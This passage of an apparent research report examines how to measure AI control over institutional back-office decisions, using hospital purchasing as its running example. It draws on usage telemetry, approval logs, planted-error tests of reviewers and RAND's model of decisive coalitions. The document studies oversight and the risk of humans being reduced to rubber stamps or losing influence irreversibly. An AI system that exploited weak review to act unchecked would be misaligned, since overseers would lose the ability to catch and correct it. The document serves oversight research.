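| Allowed to place orders without approval | 120 |

Today the vendor could truthfully announce 2,000, 1,400 or 900 customers with AI ordering, though only 120 have delegated the choice to the AI. Those 120 may differ widely in how much they delegate, so the vendor should also report the number and value of the orders that the AI placed without approval, and any limits on price, quantity or supplier.

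The disclosure should also name the company behind the model and describe what happens to orders if that model becomes unavailable. When a vendor changes a definition, it should publish the old and new counts side by side for a few quarters.

Vendors that host their customers' software already hold most of this information, since the software has to check whether an order needs approval before sending it. Salesforce reports separate figures for service agents and employee agents, so at least some vendors could probably break their totals down further. Vendors might object that competitors would learn too much, or that readers could identify a large customer in a small category. Publishing ranges would address much of both concerns, and a regulator could hold the exact numbers, as financial supervisors do with registers of technology suppliers.

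Such a disclosure would still not show how carefully buyers at the other 780 active customers check orders before approving them. But public hospitals could make the disclosure a condition when they next renew their purchasing software, without waiting for a new law.

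## Usage data from AI providers

When the hospital group's purchasing software uses a language model to read an invoice, the request usually goes to a computer run by an AI or cloud company. The company can record that request even if nobody at the hospital group knows the software includes AI. These automatic usage records, called telemetry, don't depend on anyone's memory, as surveys do, or on how an official described a contract. But the company sees only the text that enters and leaves the model. It may see the model write an order for 1,000 boxes of gloves and never learn whether anyone sent it.

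Anthropic has published statistics from its usage data in the Anthropic Economic Index since February 2025. In the first edition, 37.2% of queries to Claude concerned computing tasks such as fixing software. The company added data from its API in September 2025. These data are more relevant to back offices because an institution's software can call a model thousands of times a day without a person typing anything.

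### How Anthropic turns transcripts into statistics

Suppose the group's software sends Claude an invoice and the matching order through the API to check whether the amounts agree. The Index can include this call only if Anthropic samples it. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), the January 2026 edition, uses a sample of a million conversations from the Free, Pro and Max versions of the chatbot and a million API records, all from 13 to 20 November 2025. Each API record is one prompt and its response, with no link to earlier requests, so if the software sends a second question about the same invoice, the researchers see two unrelated records.

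The researchers do not read the sampled transcripts. They use a privacy-preserving system, identified as Clio in *aieconindex*, a software package for working with the data. A model summarises each transcript without identifying details, and the system groups similar summaries and describes each group. The researchers see these descriptions and the totals, and they leave out any task with fewer than 15 records because a very rare task might identify a customer.

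Claude then matches each record to a task in O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks of each occupation. The invoice check might match a bookkeeping clerk's task of comparing figures. Adding up the tasks gives a share for each occupation and broad occupational group. The groups Clio forms from the requests themselves can be more specific than O*NET's tasks because they don't have to fit a list written for human jobs.

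Claude also sorts each record into one of five interaction types, unless none of them fits. Anthropic calls two of these types automation and the other three augmentation.

| Interaction type | Example from purchasing | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Directive: Claude completes a task with little back-and-forth | Write an order from a stock list | Automation |
| Feedback loop: Claude does the task and receives feedback as needed | Write an order, then correct it after an error message | Automation |
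| Task iteration: the user and Claude refine the work together | Redraft a letter to a supplier several times | Augmentation |
| Learning: the user asks for information or an explanation | Explain a clause in a contract | Augmentation |
| Validation: the user asks for feedback on their own work | Check a buyer's comparison of bids | Augmentation |

A separate label rates Claude's autonomy from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme), based on how much decision-making the user leaves to it. Appel and colleagues give the example of translating a paragraph into French, which is highly automated but involves little autonomy because there is little to decide. The invoice check is similar. A request to choose a glove supplier should score higher.

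Claude's own judgement is the basis for nearly all the informative labels, including the O*NET task, the interaction type, the autonomy score and whether Claude completed the task successfully. The computers directly record only simpler facts, such as the time of a request, the product, the model and the amount of text.

Appel and colleagues compared the newer labels, including autonomy and success, with labels from a human researcher on a small set of chats that users had submitted as feedback. For the API, they tested the labels on internal and artificial data. They say that neither set fully represents real traffic, and describe the labels as "directionally accurate" rather than exact. The autonomy score is therefore better for comparing large groups of records than for deciding whether purchasing calls average 3.1 or 3.4.

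Comparing labels with records of what happened is a stronger check. In Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code, automatic records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that a model had labelled as creating or modifying code. This figure does not measure how many such sessions the model missed. A similar check for purchasing would compare calls labelled "places an order" with the orders suppliers received, but only the customer or the supplier has records of those orders.

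### What the automation share measures

Anthropic (2025) classified about 77% of records in its first API data, from August 2025, as automation, and about 75% in November. The difference may not reflect a real change, because Anthropic had switched to a newer model to label the records and had previously found that different models can give somewhat different results.

A directive record means only that Claude produced its answer with little back-and-forth, so these percentages do not show that businesses had delegated three quarters of the work they sent to Claude. If the software has Claude draft a glove order and a buyer then rewrites it, the API record is the same as if the software had sent the draft straight to the supplier. Each record also contains a single exchange, so API use is likely to look directive whatever happens before or after that exchange.

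The autonomy scores are another reason for caution. About 75% of API records counted as automation, compared with 45% of chats, yet Appel and colleagues found that chat users gave Claude more autonomy on average. Much API traffic may therefore consist of narrow tasks for which someone has already written the rules. Claude's ratings of its own work also put its success rate at 49% for API tasks and 67% for chats. If those ratings are roughly right, many API customers must have some way to catch or tolerate failures, such as a second API call, a fixed rule or a clerk.

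In its March 2026 report, based on data from 5 to 12 February, Anthropic writes that the share of automation in the API data "decreased sharply". The main text gives no percentage, and the chart is in an appendix. Businesses may have begun to work with Claude more collaboratively, but a change in the mix of traffic could also explain the drop.

By February, Claude Code had grown to a large share of the sampled API traffic. It splits a programming job into many small calls, and Anthropic labels each as a separate task. A call from the middle of a job may look like one step in a collaboration, even if the programmer gave a single instruction and no further input. For example, 75% of ordinary business calls and 45% of Claude Code calls might count as automation. If Claude Code then grew from 10% to 60% of the sample, the overall automation share would fall from 72% to 57%, even if neither kind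 of customer changed its behaviour.

This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the main text doesn't give separate automation shares for Claude Code and the rest of the API. Anthropic could settle this by publishing them. Until then, the figures are not evidence that offices had handed work over to AI when the share was 77%, or that they took it back when the share fell.

Trends in the chat data can reverse within months. Automation overtook augmentation on Claude.ai in August 2025, which suggested that users were starting to hand over whole tasks. By November augmentation led again, 52% to 45%. Appel and colleagues still thought the underlying trend was towards automation, but concluded that the August figures had exaggerated its speed.

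### How much of the traffic is back-office work

Office and administrative support tasks made up 13% of API records in November 2025, up about three percentage points since August. Because most API use counts as automation, Appel and colleagues infer that businesses were increasingly using Claude to automate "routine back-office workflows", such as handling email, processing documents and scheduling.

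The increase is probably real, but 13% is a poor estimate of back-office use. The US classification of occupations includes customer service representatives, who deal with the public, in this group. It puts buyers and logistics specialists in the business and financial group and purchasing managers under management, so the 13% would leave out much of the work of buying gloves. To get a figure for purchasing, a researcher would have to pick out individual tasks from several groups.

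Another chapter of the same January report gives the office share of API use as 15%. It also gives a higher share for computing tasks, 52% instead of 46%. Both differences would make sense if this chapter left out about an eighth of the records, perhaps those that matched no occupational task. Percentages from different editions are therefore comparable only if they have the same denominator.

The groups that Clio forms from requests come closer to specific back-office tasks. Appel and colleagues list these examples from the API:

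| Group of requests | Share of API records |
|---|---|
| Writing sales emails to other businesses | 0.47% |
| Analysing business emails and drafting replies | 0.28% |
| Building and maintaining invoice-processing systems | 0.24% |
| Sorting emails into categories | 0.23% |
| Managing calendars, meetings and appointments | 0.16% |

The invoice group amounts to about 2,400 records in the sample of a million. Judging by the group's description, many of them came from programmers writing software to process invoices. Once running, that software might process many invoices without calling Claude again. The scheduling group covers meetings and appointments rather than staff rosters. None of the five examples concerns choosing suppliers, ordering stock or planning deliveries, though purchasing may well appear elsewhere in the data.

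Anthropic's March report identifies two kinds of API workflow whose shares had at least doubled in three months. One was sales and outreach, including researching possible customers and drafting cold emails. The other was trading and market operations, in which Claude monitored markets, proposed investments and informed traders. Neither is typical back-office work, and the description of the second does not specify whether a trader or a program acted on the proposals.

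Anthropic found these workflows by looking for O*NET tasks that appeared at least 300 times and whose share of records had at least doubled. This rule favours small categories. A task that grew from 0.02% to 0.04% of records would qualify, while one that grew from 4% to 7% would not, although it added 150 times as many percentage points. The list is a reasonable way to notice new uses, but purchasing's absence from it doesn't mean that purchasing use was flat.

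### What the June 2026 edition added

Earlier editions each used about a week of data. For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic sampled conversations continuously, which reveals patterns that a single week can miss. Tax-related conversations in the United States, for example, were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Back-office work has deadlines too, and the earlier samples, from mid-November and early February, missed the end of the month, when many firms close their accounts and run payroll.

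The June edition also classifies what Claude produced. In work-related conversations in chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, the most common outputs were documents and reports (20%), followed by explanations (9%) and email drafts (7%). Output labels could be very useful for measuring AI control of purchasing if they distinguished an order from a report about an order, but the examples Anthropic has published are too broad for that.

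Anthropic also compared autonomy across its products. Claude Code scored higher than chat and Cowork for 26 of 31 types of output, and its average over all conversations was 0.37 points higher. About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more within the same kind of task. A typical chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session that did so had one human prompt. The gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model. An institution might therefore delegate more because its vendor replaced a chat window with an agent, even if the model stayed the same.

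For the first time, Anthropic also linked usage to a survey of about 9,700 people. Those who used Claude in more automated ways were as likely as others to report that they were learning more with AI. Anthropic acknowledges that such self-assessments can't rule out a loss of skills, and the accountants studied by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues had not noticed that they were losing skills they no longer practised. The respondents were also unusual, since about 30% worked in computing, compared with 4% of US employees.

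The main text of the June report doesn't include a new automation share for the API, so it doesn't explain the February drop. No later edition had appeared by mid-November, when Anthropic still listed 26 June as the date of the Index's last update.

### OpenAI's data on ChatGPT Enterprise

OpenAI has studied organisations more directly. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses the use of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot that an employer buys and administers. Its analysis of tasks covers 973 organisations and 8,696,657 messages, all from the 26th week after each organisation adopted the product. Comparing organisations at the same stage avoids mistaking recent adoption for reluctance to use the product.

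A model labels the messages, as in Anthropic's work, and assigns each to one of 60 categories. More than half of active users asked for help with documentation or technical writing during the week, and nearly half asked for help with technical digital work. Many users asked financial and tax questions, but these accounted for relatively few messages.

The categories suit general chatbot use better than back-office work. They include recipes, spirituality and fitness, but apparently nothing specific to procurement, logistics or staff scheduling. A buyer's conversation comparing glove suppliers might fall under product recommendations, market research or help with a purchase. The study is good evidence that office workers use ChatGPT for many kinds of writing and analysis, but it can't show how much purchasing they do with it.

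Finance and accounting staff made up about 5% of weekly active users at the average firm. The researchers did not know how many people each firm employed in each role, so this share is not an adoption rate. If a firm has 1,000 active users, 50 of them in finance, those 50 could be the whole finance department or a tenth of it.

The amount of text the product generated rose sevenfold from June 2025 to March 2026, and fourfold among organisations that had adopted it by June 2025. Nearly all of this came from people using a chatbot rather than from agents. The figures also exclude OpenAI's API, which an ordering system would use. Chatterji and colleagues say they do not measure what organisations did with the output.

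### Work that no single provider can see

Many institutions use several companies' models, and each company sees only the use of its own. Chatterji and colleagues cite research that covers multiple providers, including Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025). Fradkin used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and found that applications commonly use several models at once. The hospital group's software might use a cheap model to read invoices and a more expensive one to examine disputed amounts. If the vendor then moved the disputed amounts from Claude to a rival model, Anthropic's data would show a fall in use even though AI was doing as much of the group's work as before.

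OpenRouter can observe such a switch, which makes its data useful for studying competition and shared suppliers. But its customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more often than other AI users. A hospital group that buys AI as part of its accounting software may never send a request through OpenRouter.

Anthropic's API sample also excludes traffic through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex, two services through which customers can use Claude. Large institutions often prefer to buy through a cloud company they already have a contract with, so the sample may miss some of the biggest purchasing departments. Even when a software vendor calls Anthropic directly, the account normally belongs to the vendor, so Anthropic might see a million requests from one company without knowing that they came from 300 hospitals.

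Models that institutions run on their own computers send no usage records to the developer by default. Providers' usage data also omit older machine learning and solvers, which include some of the longest-established automation in back offices. A forecasting model trained on the group's past orders could set the quantity of every glove purchase, and a solver could draw up every roster, without calling a language model.

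Finally, providers rarely know what happens to an answer after the API returns it. They can study approvals inside their own agents, where the answer and the user's response are recorded together. But if a buyer uses the company's purchasing system to reject an order that Claude drafted, Anthropic has no record of the rejection.

Anthropic can follow the work further within its own company, where it is both provider and customer. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) combined records of AI use with the company's data on staff and output. By August 2026, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. The company also began processing more contracts as its use of agents spread. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. They probably did not read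 it all, and the researchers describe employees building tools to monitor the agents instead. Results from an AI company are a poor guide to a typical hospital, but any large employer could combine its records in the same way.

Interviews can supply some of the missing context at other firms. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees reported reduced hiring but few layoffs, and the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. Telemetry would show more calls after such a reorganisation, but not that the firm had stopped hiring clerks to do the work.

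### One large order and a thousand addresses

Suppose the hospital group's software calls a model 1,001 times in a day. In 1,000 of those calls, the model puts suppliers' addresses into a standard format, using 200 tokens per call. In the other call, it checks a £2 million order for scanners against the budget, using 2,000 tokens, and returns "approve". The purchasing system then sends the order without human approval.

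The approval accounts for 0.1% of the calls, about 1% of the tokens and all of the money. Counting calls would suggest that the group uses AI mostly to tidy its address book. The automation share would not show the approval's importance either, because all 1,001 calls are probably directive and so count as automation. The share would then be 100%, and it would stay there if the group gave the approval, its most important delegation, back to a manager.

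The autonomy score could rank tasks in the wrong order for measuring control over an institution. Anthropic found high scores for making websites, games and presentations, which involve many choices, and low scores for calculations and questions with short answers. A yes-or-no approval seems closer to a short-answer question, so it could score lower than making a game that has no effect on the institution's operations.

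Weighting calls by tokens is also unreliable, because a short answer can commit a lot of money. Anthropic found that conversations about the tasks of better-paid occupations tend to use more tokens, so computing cost rises with the value of the work on average. But conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks, although pharmacists earn nearly three times as much.

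Rare decisions may also be missing from the published data. If one API call in 100,000 approves a large purchase, a sample of a million should contain about ten such calls. That is below Anthropic's threshold of 15, so Anthropic would probably leave the task out. Lowering the threshold would be a bad idea because it protects customers. A larger sample would solve the problem for tasks that many customers share, since ten million records should contain about 100 such approvals.

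Customers could attach a few facts to each API call, such as the business function, the amount of money affected and whether a person must approve the result. The customer's software already has these facts because it needs them to process the order. Providers could then publish, in broad ranges, the value of orders that went ahead without individual approval. But the data would show only whether the procedure required approval, so orders that a manager approved without reading would still count as checked.

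### Conflicts of interest and outside access

Anthropic and OpenAI profit from the technology they are measuring. Both have reason to show that businesses use it widely and that it helps workers rather than replacing them. Anthropic says on its *Economics* page that it funds outside research as well as publishing its own. Holtz and Tambe, both university researchers, worked on the ChatGPT Enterprise study as paid contractors for OpenAI. For part of the study, the team used a random sample of customers to limit what it disclosed about OpenAI's business.

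The companies have published some unfavourable results, including a 49% success rate, which suggests they aren't simply promoting their products. Appel and colleagues also lowered their estimate of how much Claude could add to annual US productivity growth after allowing for its failures, from 1.8 percentage points to 1.2 using chat data and 1.0 using API data. A conflict of interest is more likely to influence which questions the companies ask. Neither company has published how often its models choose a supplier or release a payment, and a high number might alarm customers and regulators.

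Despite this problem, the data are worth using, because only the providers can see the transcripts and researchers would otherwise have very little to work with. It is sensible to trust the simple counts, treat the labels as rough, and put little weight on small changes between editions. Anthropic publishes its data under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, so outsiders can repeat the calculations, but they can't check whether Claude labelled a transcript correctly.

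The quickest improvement would be for providers to apply outside researchers' questions to their own samples of usage data. A researcher could write a label such as "chooses a supplier, places an order or approves a payment", and the provider would return only totals. This would expose no transcripts and need little new technology. The provider would still control the sample, so an auditor should confirm how it was drawn and which products and customers it left out.

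Checking the labels requires transcripts from customers who consent. For example, ten hospital groups could give independent researchers a few thousand API records, along with what happened to each order. People would label the records without seeing Claude's labels, then compare both sets with the outcomes. The comparison would show how many "directive" records led to an action that nobody reviewed. Using another company's model to check the labels would be cheaper but less convincing, because different models often make the same mistakes.

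A national statistical office could collect confidential usage totals for each business customer from AI providers and match them to the firms in its surveys. It could then estimate how much AI use its surveys miss by counting the firms that reported none but made API calls. Statistical offices already protect sensitive business data, so firms might trust them more than a university or a competitor. The main difficulty is that many of the accounts belong to software vendors, which would have to report which customers their calls were for. Cloud resellers would also have to report usage in the same categories as the AI companies.

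Governments would probably need to require AI providers to share usage data, because a company that volunteered would bear the cost and reveal its market position while its rivals did not. The European Union's Digital Services Act is a partial precedent, since it lets vetted researchers request data from very large online platforms. However, it concerns the risks those platforms create for the public and doesn't give researchers a general right to see business customers' API traffic. A rule for AI providers could be narrower, covering totals by business function and reported level of approval without giving access to the text of anyone's orders.

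## Approval logs, overrides and tests of human review

AI providers rarely learn what happens to an order their model writes, but the hospital group's purchasing software usually records it. These records come closer to measuring control than any outside source, because they cover individual decisions and the people who could have changed them. They need careful interpretation, since a buyer can approve orders without reading them.

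### What a decision log can record

A good log entry for the first glove order from a new supplier might contain these facts:

| Recorded fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Who or what proposed the order | Ordering agent, 9:02 |
| The options | 40 ranked suppliers, of which the buyer opened one file |
| Who approved it | A buyer, 9:41 |
| How long the buyer had the record open | 40 seconds |
| What the buyer changed | Nothing |
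| When the order became final | 18:00, the supplier's deadline for cancellations |

A signed order form would contain only the third of these facts. With the full ranking, an auditor could check whether any of the 39 suppliers the buyer ignored deserved a closer look. Forty seconds is too short to compare even a few suppliers, unless the buyer did so beforehand. A longer time would be weaker evidence of how carefully the buyer reviewed the order, because the buyer might have left the record open while doing something else. The deadline matters only if someone looks at the order before then.

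Some companies already calculate figures of this kind. The Chinese online retailer JD.com has an "automation rate", which *ORPR* (2025) defines as the percentage of replenishment decisions that models produce and the company adopts. When JD.com tested a new ordering model for 30 days in September 2025, managers prioritized products with high automation rates so that human changes would interfere less with the comparison. The company must therefore have the rate for individual products, and other large retailers could probably calculate it too.

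A fuller log can also show how people and AI share the work of finding mistakes. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traced who introduced, noticed and fixed each error while a person and a team of AI agents ran three experiments. The person noticed 12% of the agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third, often by seeing that a result made no scientific sense. But an agent almost always made the correction, so an override rate that counted only human changes would have missed nearly all of this person's influence.

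Even the most detailed approval log omits errors that nobody noticed. If the AI misreads an invoice and a clerk approves it, the log entry looks the same as one for an invoice the AI read correctly.

### Two explanations for a 1% override rate

The override rate, the share of AI recommendations that people change or reject, depends on which recommendations the total includes. If staff change 10 of 1,000 invoice recommendations, the rate is 1%. But if the software settled 600 of them without showing them to anyone, the rate for the 400 that staff saw is 2.5%.

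Suppose that staff did see all 1,000 and accepted 990. The AI may be accurate, or staff may be approving invoices without reading them. To find out, the hospital group could plant 20 invoices with known errors among the real ones. If staff catch 19, they are clearly reading the invoices, but if they catch five, their catch rate is only 25%.

The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors got through. If all 10 changes corrected real errors, and staff catch real errors as often as planted ones, a catch rate of 25% means the AI made about 40 errors (10 ÷ 0.25) and the group paid about 30 wrong invoices. A catch rate of 95% means the AI made about 10 or 11, and at most one got through.

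If a share *e* of recommendations are wrong, and staff change a share *c* of the wrong ones and a share *f* of the correct ones, the override rate is *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*. The override rate alone therefore cannot determine *e*, *c* and *f*. Planted errors measure *c*, and rechecking a sample of the changes would show how many were mistaken.

Twenty planted invoices are enough to tell a catch rate of 25% from one of 95%, but too few for a precise estimate. If reviewers catch five of the 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 9% to 49%, so the number of real errors could be from about 20 to 115. Catching 50 out of 200 would narrow the range for the catch rate to 19% to 32%. The group could spread 200 planted invoices over a year, at about four a week among 2,000 real ones. This would also keep errors rare, which matters because staff who suddenly find many errors are likely to start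 reading more carefully.

*EduPanel* (2026) describes a test of this kind outside the back office, in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. If invoice clerks disagreed at the same overall rates and 4% of recommendations were wrong, they would object to about 11% of all recommendations, and about 85% of those objections would be mistaken. Poor review can therefore produce a high override rate as easily as a low one.

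The choice of planted errors strongly affects the result. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all omissions, made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. People may miss different errors, but a missing discount is probably harder for a clerk to notice than a wrong total. The hospital group should therefore plant omissions as well as duplicate invoices and altered bank details. It could also include a few accurate but improper payments, to test whether staff still act as a check on management. The software would have to block payment of any planted invoice that staff approved.

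Without such tests, forecasts of what human review will achieve are based on guesses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates using AI to flag mistakes in American food benefits, and assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags. In the simulation, if reviewers check only flagged cases, 21 jurisdictions meet the payment error target with every flagged error corrected, and 17 meet it with 60% corrected. A state could measure its own staff's correction rate by planting a few hundred test cases.

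### When overrides improve the result

A clerk who catches an error in an invoice has usually improved the invoice. It is harder to tell whether a hospital buyer improves an order for gloves by changing the quantity, because nobody yet knows how many the wards will need.

The best recent evidence comes from a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, which covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. Merchants could change the forecasts fed into the ordering algorithm for some products, while the algorithm ran without intervention for others. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports that the merchants' changes raised profits by 4.92% on average. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, in *Web Appendix to "Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs"*, show that the fifth of products with the highest margins accounted for about 97% of the net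 gain. The changes reduced profits for products between the 20th and 40th percentiles of margin.

The experiment also shows that an override rate alone is a poor measure of whether overrides help. Merchants intervened on 82% of established products in the higher-margin half and 79% in the lower-margin half. Their changes increased profits in the higher-margin half but had no clear effect in the lower-margin half. The merchants may have thought harder about the products that earned the most, or known more about them.

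An earlier experiment at a car-parts retailer had the opposite overall result. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020) found that merchants who overrode a data-driven tool reduced profitability by 5.77%, although they did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing. Such products have short sales histories, so a merchant is more likely to know something missing from the data. In the later experiment, merchants changed the forecasts rather than overriding the tool itself, which may explain part of the difference.

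In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that, across many firms, human adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of products. A hospital group whose buyers rarely change the AI's quantities may therefore be losing very little.

These studies mostly concern conventional forecasting software, but Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested people working with a language model in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*. In a classroom game, 69 participants ordered stock for three products, and the division of work between participant and model was different for each product. The table gives the average score for each arrangement. Higher scores mean more profit.

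| Who decided the orders | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard ordering formula alone | 0.376 |
| A person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Language model, advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four rounds | 0.464 |
| A person, advised by the formula and the language model | 0.534 |

People who made the final decision with the model's advice did better than the model alone by a statistically significant margin. They tended to depart from its advice after sudden changes in demand. They also ordered more when earlier deliveries had gone missing, which the model sometimes overlooked. But people who could only give occasional guidance scored no better than the model alone. If this holds in real purchasing, a manager who sets the AI's strategy once a month may add much less than one who reviews each order, though reviewing takes far more time.

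The result is encouraging for human review, but participants considered only one product at a time, while a real buyer may have hundreds. Baek and colleagues also note that stronger models or better ways of giving guidance could narrow or reverse the difference between the two arrangements.

Better explanations do not necessarily change what reviewers do. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave nurses and shift planners a prototype that suggested roster changes, each of which they could accept or decline. The participants wore eye-tracking glasses, which record attention far better than time stamps. They liked the explanations, but seeing them had no significant effect on how often they accepted the advice. They also often misread the ranges that showed how uncertain the forecasts were. A vendor therefore cannot show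 that buyers review orders better just by adding an explanation to its approval screen.

A more accurate AI can lead to more uncorrected errors if people come to trust it too much. Suppose that 4% of an AI's orders are wrong and staff catch 80% of the errors, so 0.8% of all orders go out wrong. If a new model halves the error rate to 2% but staff relax and catch only 40% of the errors, 1.2% go out wrong. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) derive a similar reversal from a mathematical model in which people who overrate an AI put too little effort into each task. In the model, better AI always improves the joint result when people judge its ability correctly. Qi and Wang also cite work by Bastani and Cachon showing that motivating people to stay vigilant becomes harder as AI becomes more reliable.

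An institution can check its overrides by keeping the AI's original proposals. If the AI proposed 1,000 boxes of gloves, a buyer ordered 1,400 and the wards used 1,300, the buyer was closer. Over a few hundred orders, the institution would learn which buyers' changes help and for which products. This doesn't work for choosing suppliers, because nobody finds out how the rejected supplier would have performed.

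### Approvals and interruptions in Anthropic's agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is one of the few large studies of how people supervise AI agents at work. It uses sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's API. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running a program or sending a message.

Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default. New users turned on automatic approval for all actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, although experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.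 A log of approvals alone would omit the interruptions and make it look as if these users had stopped supervising.

Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The API data cover more kinds of work. About 73% of tool calls appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Both figures come from Claude's classification of the text around each call. When Anthropic checked a sample, Claude's labels were nearly always right when they indicated that no person was involved, but they sometimes indicated a person when there was none, so 73% is an upper limit on the involvement visible in the text. Total human involvement could still be higher, because a customer's staff may review the results later, where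 Anthropic can't see it.

The 0.8% is less reassuring than it sounds. Like any count of API calls, it gives every call equal weight, though one order that the hospital group can't cancel may matter more than a hundred price checks.

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls and back-office automation for roughly 9%. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent. The 73% and 0.8% figures cover all these fields together, and the findings on approval come mainly from programmers, so they may not apply to purchasing. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but a buyer may need weeks to discover that a supplier was a bad choice.

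Anthropic concludes that governments should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic sells agents and so benefits from this advice, but the planted-error results give it some support. A rule that a person must approve each invoice achieves little if that person catches only a quarter of the errors. Requiring a minimum catch rate instead would let institutions decide how to reach it.

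### RAND's model of decisive coalitions

Logs and tests describe one step at a time. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes a way to describe how power is divided across a whole decision. The report, published in April by the American research organisation RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision.

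Moon and Boudreaux's central concept is the decisive coalition, a group that can determine the outcome if all its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. They propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition, meaning how many members are people and how many are AI systems.

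Suppose three managers at the hospital group choose suppliers by majority vote. Any two of them can decide, so there are three minimal coalitions, each with two people. The group then gives votes to two AI systems, one that scores price and one that scores risk. A majority now needs three votes out of five. Sixteen coalitions can decide, and ten of these are minimal, with three members each. One of the ten has all three managers, six have two managers and one AI, and three have one manager and both AIs.

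The managers still hold most of the votes, but they can be sure of getting their way only if all three agree. The AIs cannot decide alone, but if both run on the same model and always agree, they need only one manager to vote with them. If each manager and the pair of AIs are equally likely to vote either way, the AIs will be on the winning side in seven votes out of eight, and each manager in five out of eight.

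| Voters, deciding by majority | Minimal decisive coalitions | Members in each | Can people decide alone? | Can AI decide alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 3 | 2 | Yes, any two | No |
| Three people, two AIs | 10 | 3 | Only if all three agree | No |
| Two people, three AIs | 10 | 3 | No | Only if all three agree |
| Three people with one vote each, one AI with four | 1 | 1 | No | Yes |

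The minimal coalitions in the second and third rows are the same in number and size, so only their membership shows that people can no longer decide by themselves. In the last row, the managers still vote, but their votes never affect the result. *Voting Systems*, a mathematics textbook chapter, calls such a voter a "dummy".

The last row also shows the model's end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how close an institution is to this point, beyond which the loss of human influence could become irreversible. The number of coalitions is not enough to identify the danger, because under ordinary centralisation, one human director who makes every decision would also be a single minimal coalition.

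In the model, people can lose influence when institutions remove them from decisions, give AI systems decision-making power, or let AI determine which options people see. The third is the hardest to measure. If an AI reduces 40 suppliers to three before the managers vote, the voting rule and all the figures in the table stay the same. To measure the AI's influence, a researcher would have to treat the shortlisting as a separate decision, in which the AI alone excludes the other 37 suppliers.

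Most back-office decisions are made through chains of approval rather than votes. When an AI proposes an order and a buyer must approve it, the formal rule has one minimal coalition, the AI and the buyer together. The rule therefore shows the buyer as essential even if the buyer approves everything unread and the AI in effect decides alone. Only evidence of what the buyer actually does can distinguish this from careful review. A catch rate of 25% would mean that the buyer approves three out of four wrong orders. Such a figure would also help officials apply the US government's "principal basis" test.

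Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes decisions and regular checks on whether institutions could restore human decision-making. Switch-off exercises would provide those checks. A minimum number of people would be easy to enforce, but institutions could meet it with people who never read what they sign. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux names more practical warning signs, including how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks one AI handles.

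### Who could collect the evidence, and at what cost

Internal auditors could start soonest, since they already have access to the records and can plant errors without publishing anything. But they work for the institution, and its managers may not welcome a finding that reviewers catch only 25% of planted errors. External auditors already test whether a company's payment controls work, and could add the approval of AI recommendations to those tests. RAND is developing "agency audits", which governments, companies or researchers could use to assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making.

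A regulator could require all hospitals to report the same few figures, such as the value of orders that no person reviewed and the share of planted errors that reviewers caught. It would have to define these figures strictly, because a hospital could raise the share caught by planting obvious errors. The regulator could prevent this by supplying the invoices with planted errors itself.

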